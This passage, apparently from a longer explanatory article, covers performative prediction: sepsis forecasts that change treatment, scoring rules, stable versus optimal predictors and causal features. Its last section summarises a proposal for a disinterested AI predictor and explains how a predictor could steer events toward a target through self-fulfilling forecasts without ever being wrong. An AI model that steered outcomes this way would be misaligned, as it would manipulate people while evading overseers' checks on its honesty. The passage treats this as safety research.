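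One solution is to pay the forecaster according to what the decision-maker wants, here survival. The forecaster then does best if the hospital chooses A, but forecasts of 90 percent for A and 10 percent for B would achieve this just as well as honest ones. Adding a small bonus for accuracy about the treatment actually used makes 50 percent the single best forecast for A. The bonus must be small enough that the forecaster doesn't gain by steering the hospital to B.

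The other solution is to remove the advantage of easy predictions. If the true probability is p and the forecast is f, the average Brier penalty is

(p − f)² + p(1 − p).

The second part is the unavoidable uncertainty. The hospital can estimate it from repeated cases and subtract it, which leaves only the forecaster's error. The lie in the table then no longer lowers the forecaster's penalty, but it doesn't raise it either, because the forecast for B is correct. To penalize the lie, the hospital would sometimes have to use A. If it gave A to one patient in ten at random, the lie would add 0.1 × (0.5 − 0.2)² = 0.009 to the average penalty per patient. The randomly chosen patients would benefit here, but if the forecaster were honest, they would get the worse treatment.

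### Stable and optimal predictors

Most machine-learning research on this subject uses a more general framework called performative prediction, which dates from 2020. A predictor has parameters θ, and deploying it produces data with a distribution D(θ). In the notation of causal models, D(θ) is P(X, Y | do(Π = π_θ)). Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, survey the work on this framework. They write Risk(θ, D(θ′)) for the average loss of predictor θ on the data that appear while θ′ is in use, and define two goals:

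- A **stable** point θ_S has the lowest Risk(θ, D(θ_S)) of any θ. Refitting the predictor to the data it produces gives the same predictor again.
- An **optimal** point θ_O has the lowest Risk(θ, D(θ)) of any θ. Each candidate is judged on the data that it would itself produce.

The septic shock example shows the difference. Doctors treat a share R of patients, the predictor is a single number, and the loss is the squared error.

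| Forecast | Patients who go into shock | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 35.7% (stable) | 35.7% | 0.230 |
| 38.9% (optimal) | 34.4% | 0.228 |
| 100% | 10% | 0.900 |

The optimal forecast slightly exaggerates the risk. The exaggeration leads doctors to treat more patients, and treated patients' outcomes are easier to predict, which reduces prediction error by more than the exaggeration adds. Neither this forecast nor an accurate one minimizes the number of patients who go into shock. To do that, the developer would have to make the loss function penalize shock itself, and the optimal forecast would then be 100 percent.

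Repeated refitting finds the stable point here. The first predictor, fitted while nobody gets treatment, forecasts 50 percent, and the next versions forecast 30, 38 and 35 percent, settling at about 36. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that this works if the loss has a suitable shape and the data change smoothly and not too strongly with θ. If the data respond more strongly, the forecasts can alternate forever, as they may in Liley and colleagues' drug example. The optimal point is usually harder to find because a developer must know how every alternative predictor would perform on the data produced by deploying it, whereas checking stability requires data from only one predictor.

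Perdomo's randomized forecasts don't require outcomes to respond smoothly to the forecast. With two possible outcomes, squared error and a suitable collection of tests, they are also approximately stable. But Perdomo proves that a predictor can pass every bounded test and still have the highest possible error on the data it induces. For example, suppose every forecast fulfils itself, so that P(Y = 1 | do(R)) = R. A forecast of 50 percent is then perfectly calibrated, and refitting would never move the predictor away from it, but its average squared error is 0.25. Forecasts of 0 and 100 percent are also calibrated, and their error is zero.

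Conditional forecasts avoid the conflict between stability and optimality. In the septic shock example, the risks of 50 percent without treatment and 10 percent with it are the same whatever the predictor's output. A developer who records treatment can learn both risks from one round of data, and refitting changes nothing. Boeken and colleagues prove that the result is both stable and optimal if the target is forecast-invariant, every action has some chance of occurring, and the loss excludes unavoidable uncertainty. With ordinary squared error, overstating the risk could still lower a predictor's loss by causing more patients to get treatment.

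The function D(θ) represents the change that deployment causes in the data, but not the mechanism behind it. It has no separate variable for the doctor's action, and in the basic framework people react to every predictor as though it were the first, which leaves out alert fatigue. Boeken and colleagues point out in their 2024 paper on hospital deployment that the framework also has no setting in which the predictor is off, so it can't express the deployment effect. Their baseline predictor, which estimates the risk with the software off, doesn't generally minimize performative risk, but it is stable under their repeated regression method.

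### Predicting from direct causes

Deployment can also change the inputs. In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of 84 works, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) distinguish changes in the inputs a predictor receives from changes in how those inputs relate to outcomes. A triage system that alters which patients come to hospital causes the first kind of change, which would appear in a causal graph as an arrow from Π to X. A readmission forecast that leads to successful follow-up care causes the second, through R → A → Y. Fybish and Susnjak found no straightforward way for practitioners to judge how serious these effects are in a particular case, and they proposed a matrix that compares an effect's strength with its impact.

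The bank whose higher interest rates make default more likely can face both problems. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that forecasting default at each interest rate might deal with the effect of the rates. But customers may also learn what the bank looks for and change their payment patterns to get a better score, which is harder to fix.

*Causal Prediction Can Induce Performative Stability* (Kulynych, 2022) offers a partial answer. Suppose income directly affects repayment, while the number of credit cards is only correlated with it. The correlation disappears if customers cancel cards to improve their scores, but customers who raise their income become more likely to repay, so a predictor based on income stays accurate. Such a predictor may need no refitting even though its use changes the population.

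The condition differs between two versions of the paper's abstract. One requires the features to form a Markov blanket of the target, a set of variables whose values, once known, make the target independent of all other variables. The other allows only features that directly affect the target. The difference can matter because a Markov blanket usually includes effects of the target, such as the symptoms of a disease. If deploying a pneumonia predictor leads doctors to suppress coughs, coughing becomes a weaker sign of pneumonia.

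A sepsis alert mainly changes treatment, which is a direct cause of the outcome. A predictor that uses only vital signs on arrival omits treatment, so its forecasts may go wrong after deployment even if every vital sign it uses affects survival. With treatment added as an input, the predictor forecasts the outcome conditional on the treatment given. A stable predictor may still be a poor one, as the example of self-fulfilling forecasts shows.

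### A predictor that treats its own outputs as interventions

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, apply these ideas to a proposed general-purpose AI system that would estimate the probability of statements about the world and have no stake in what happens. They worry that AI systems trained on the results of their outputs will learn to steer events, and they want a predictor that can foresee the effects of its answers without choosing answers because of those effects.

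Bengio and colleagues require, among other things, that the predictor learn to estimate P(Y = 1 | X, do(R = r)), where R is its own released output. The do(·) matters because, as in the first sepsis table, an observed alert is evidence that the patient was already severely ill, and a forced alert is not. A predictor that treated its own possible output as ordinary evidence would confuse the two. They therefore require that fixing an output change only the predictor's estimates of later events.

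Under the same requirement, no training signal may pass back through released outputs. In the septic shock example, a developer who adjusted the predictor to reduce its error after release would push the forecast from 36 to 39 percent, which would reward the predictor for changing what doctors do. Under the proposed design, the training data are fixed before release, and each question has one target answer, which depends on those data and the system's prior beliefs and doesn't have to be a fixed point.

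The circularity returns when the system has to decide which number to release. Bengio and colleagues want a released forecast q to satisfy

q = P(Y = 1 | X, do(R = q)),

and they leave the search for q to ordinary code outside the predictor, which people can inspect. If several values qualify, the code chooses between them by explicit criteria, such as safety. If none does, it can release one that comes close, and it can withhold an answer that appears too dangerous.

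In the distancing example, the closest value is exactly 50 percent, which is wrong by half and leads to many infections. A forecast of 50.1 percent is only slightly more wrong and leads to few infections. Because the two are almost equally accurate, the code needs another criterion for choosing between them, and that criterion is better written down where people can see it than hidden in a trained network.

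A different danger arises when several forecasts would each be correct. Bengio and colleagues imagine a point that moves one step left or right at a time. If the predictor announces a probability between 25 and 75 percent that the point will move right, the point moves right with that probability, so any announcement in that range is correct. The predictor could therefore steer the point to a target without ever making an incorrect forecast, by announcing 75 percent whenever the point is left of the target and 25 percent whenever it is right of it.

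To prevent this, they require training to make no distinction between futures that are equivalent under the system's prior beliefs, such as mirror images of each other. A predictor with the same symmetry can't draw the point towards a target on the right from both sides. They acknowledge that it can still draw the point towards the middle, and that the training requirement is hard to test from the outside. The paper sets out requirements and a theoretical argument for them, but no working system. It also allows later versions to train on records of what earlier outputs did. Those versions would still have to separate the effects of earlier outputs from everything else in the records, which is difficult when those outputs were computed from the same inputs.
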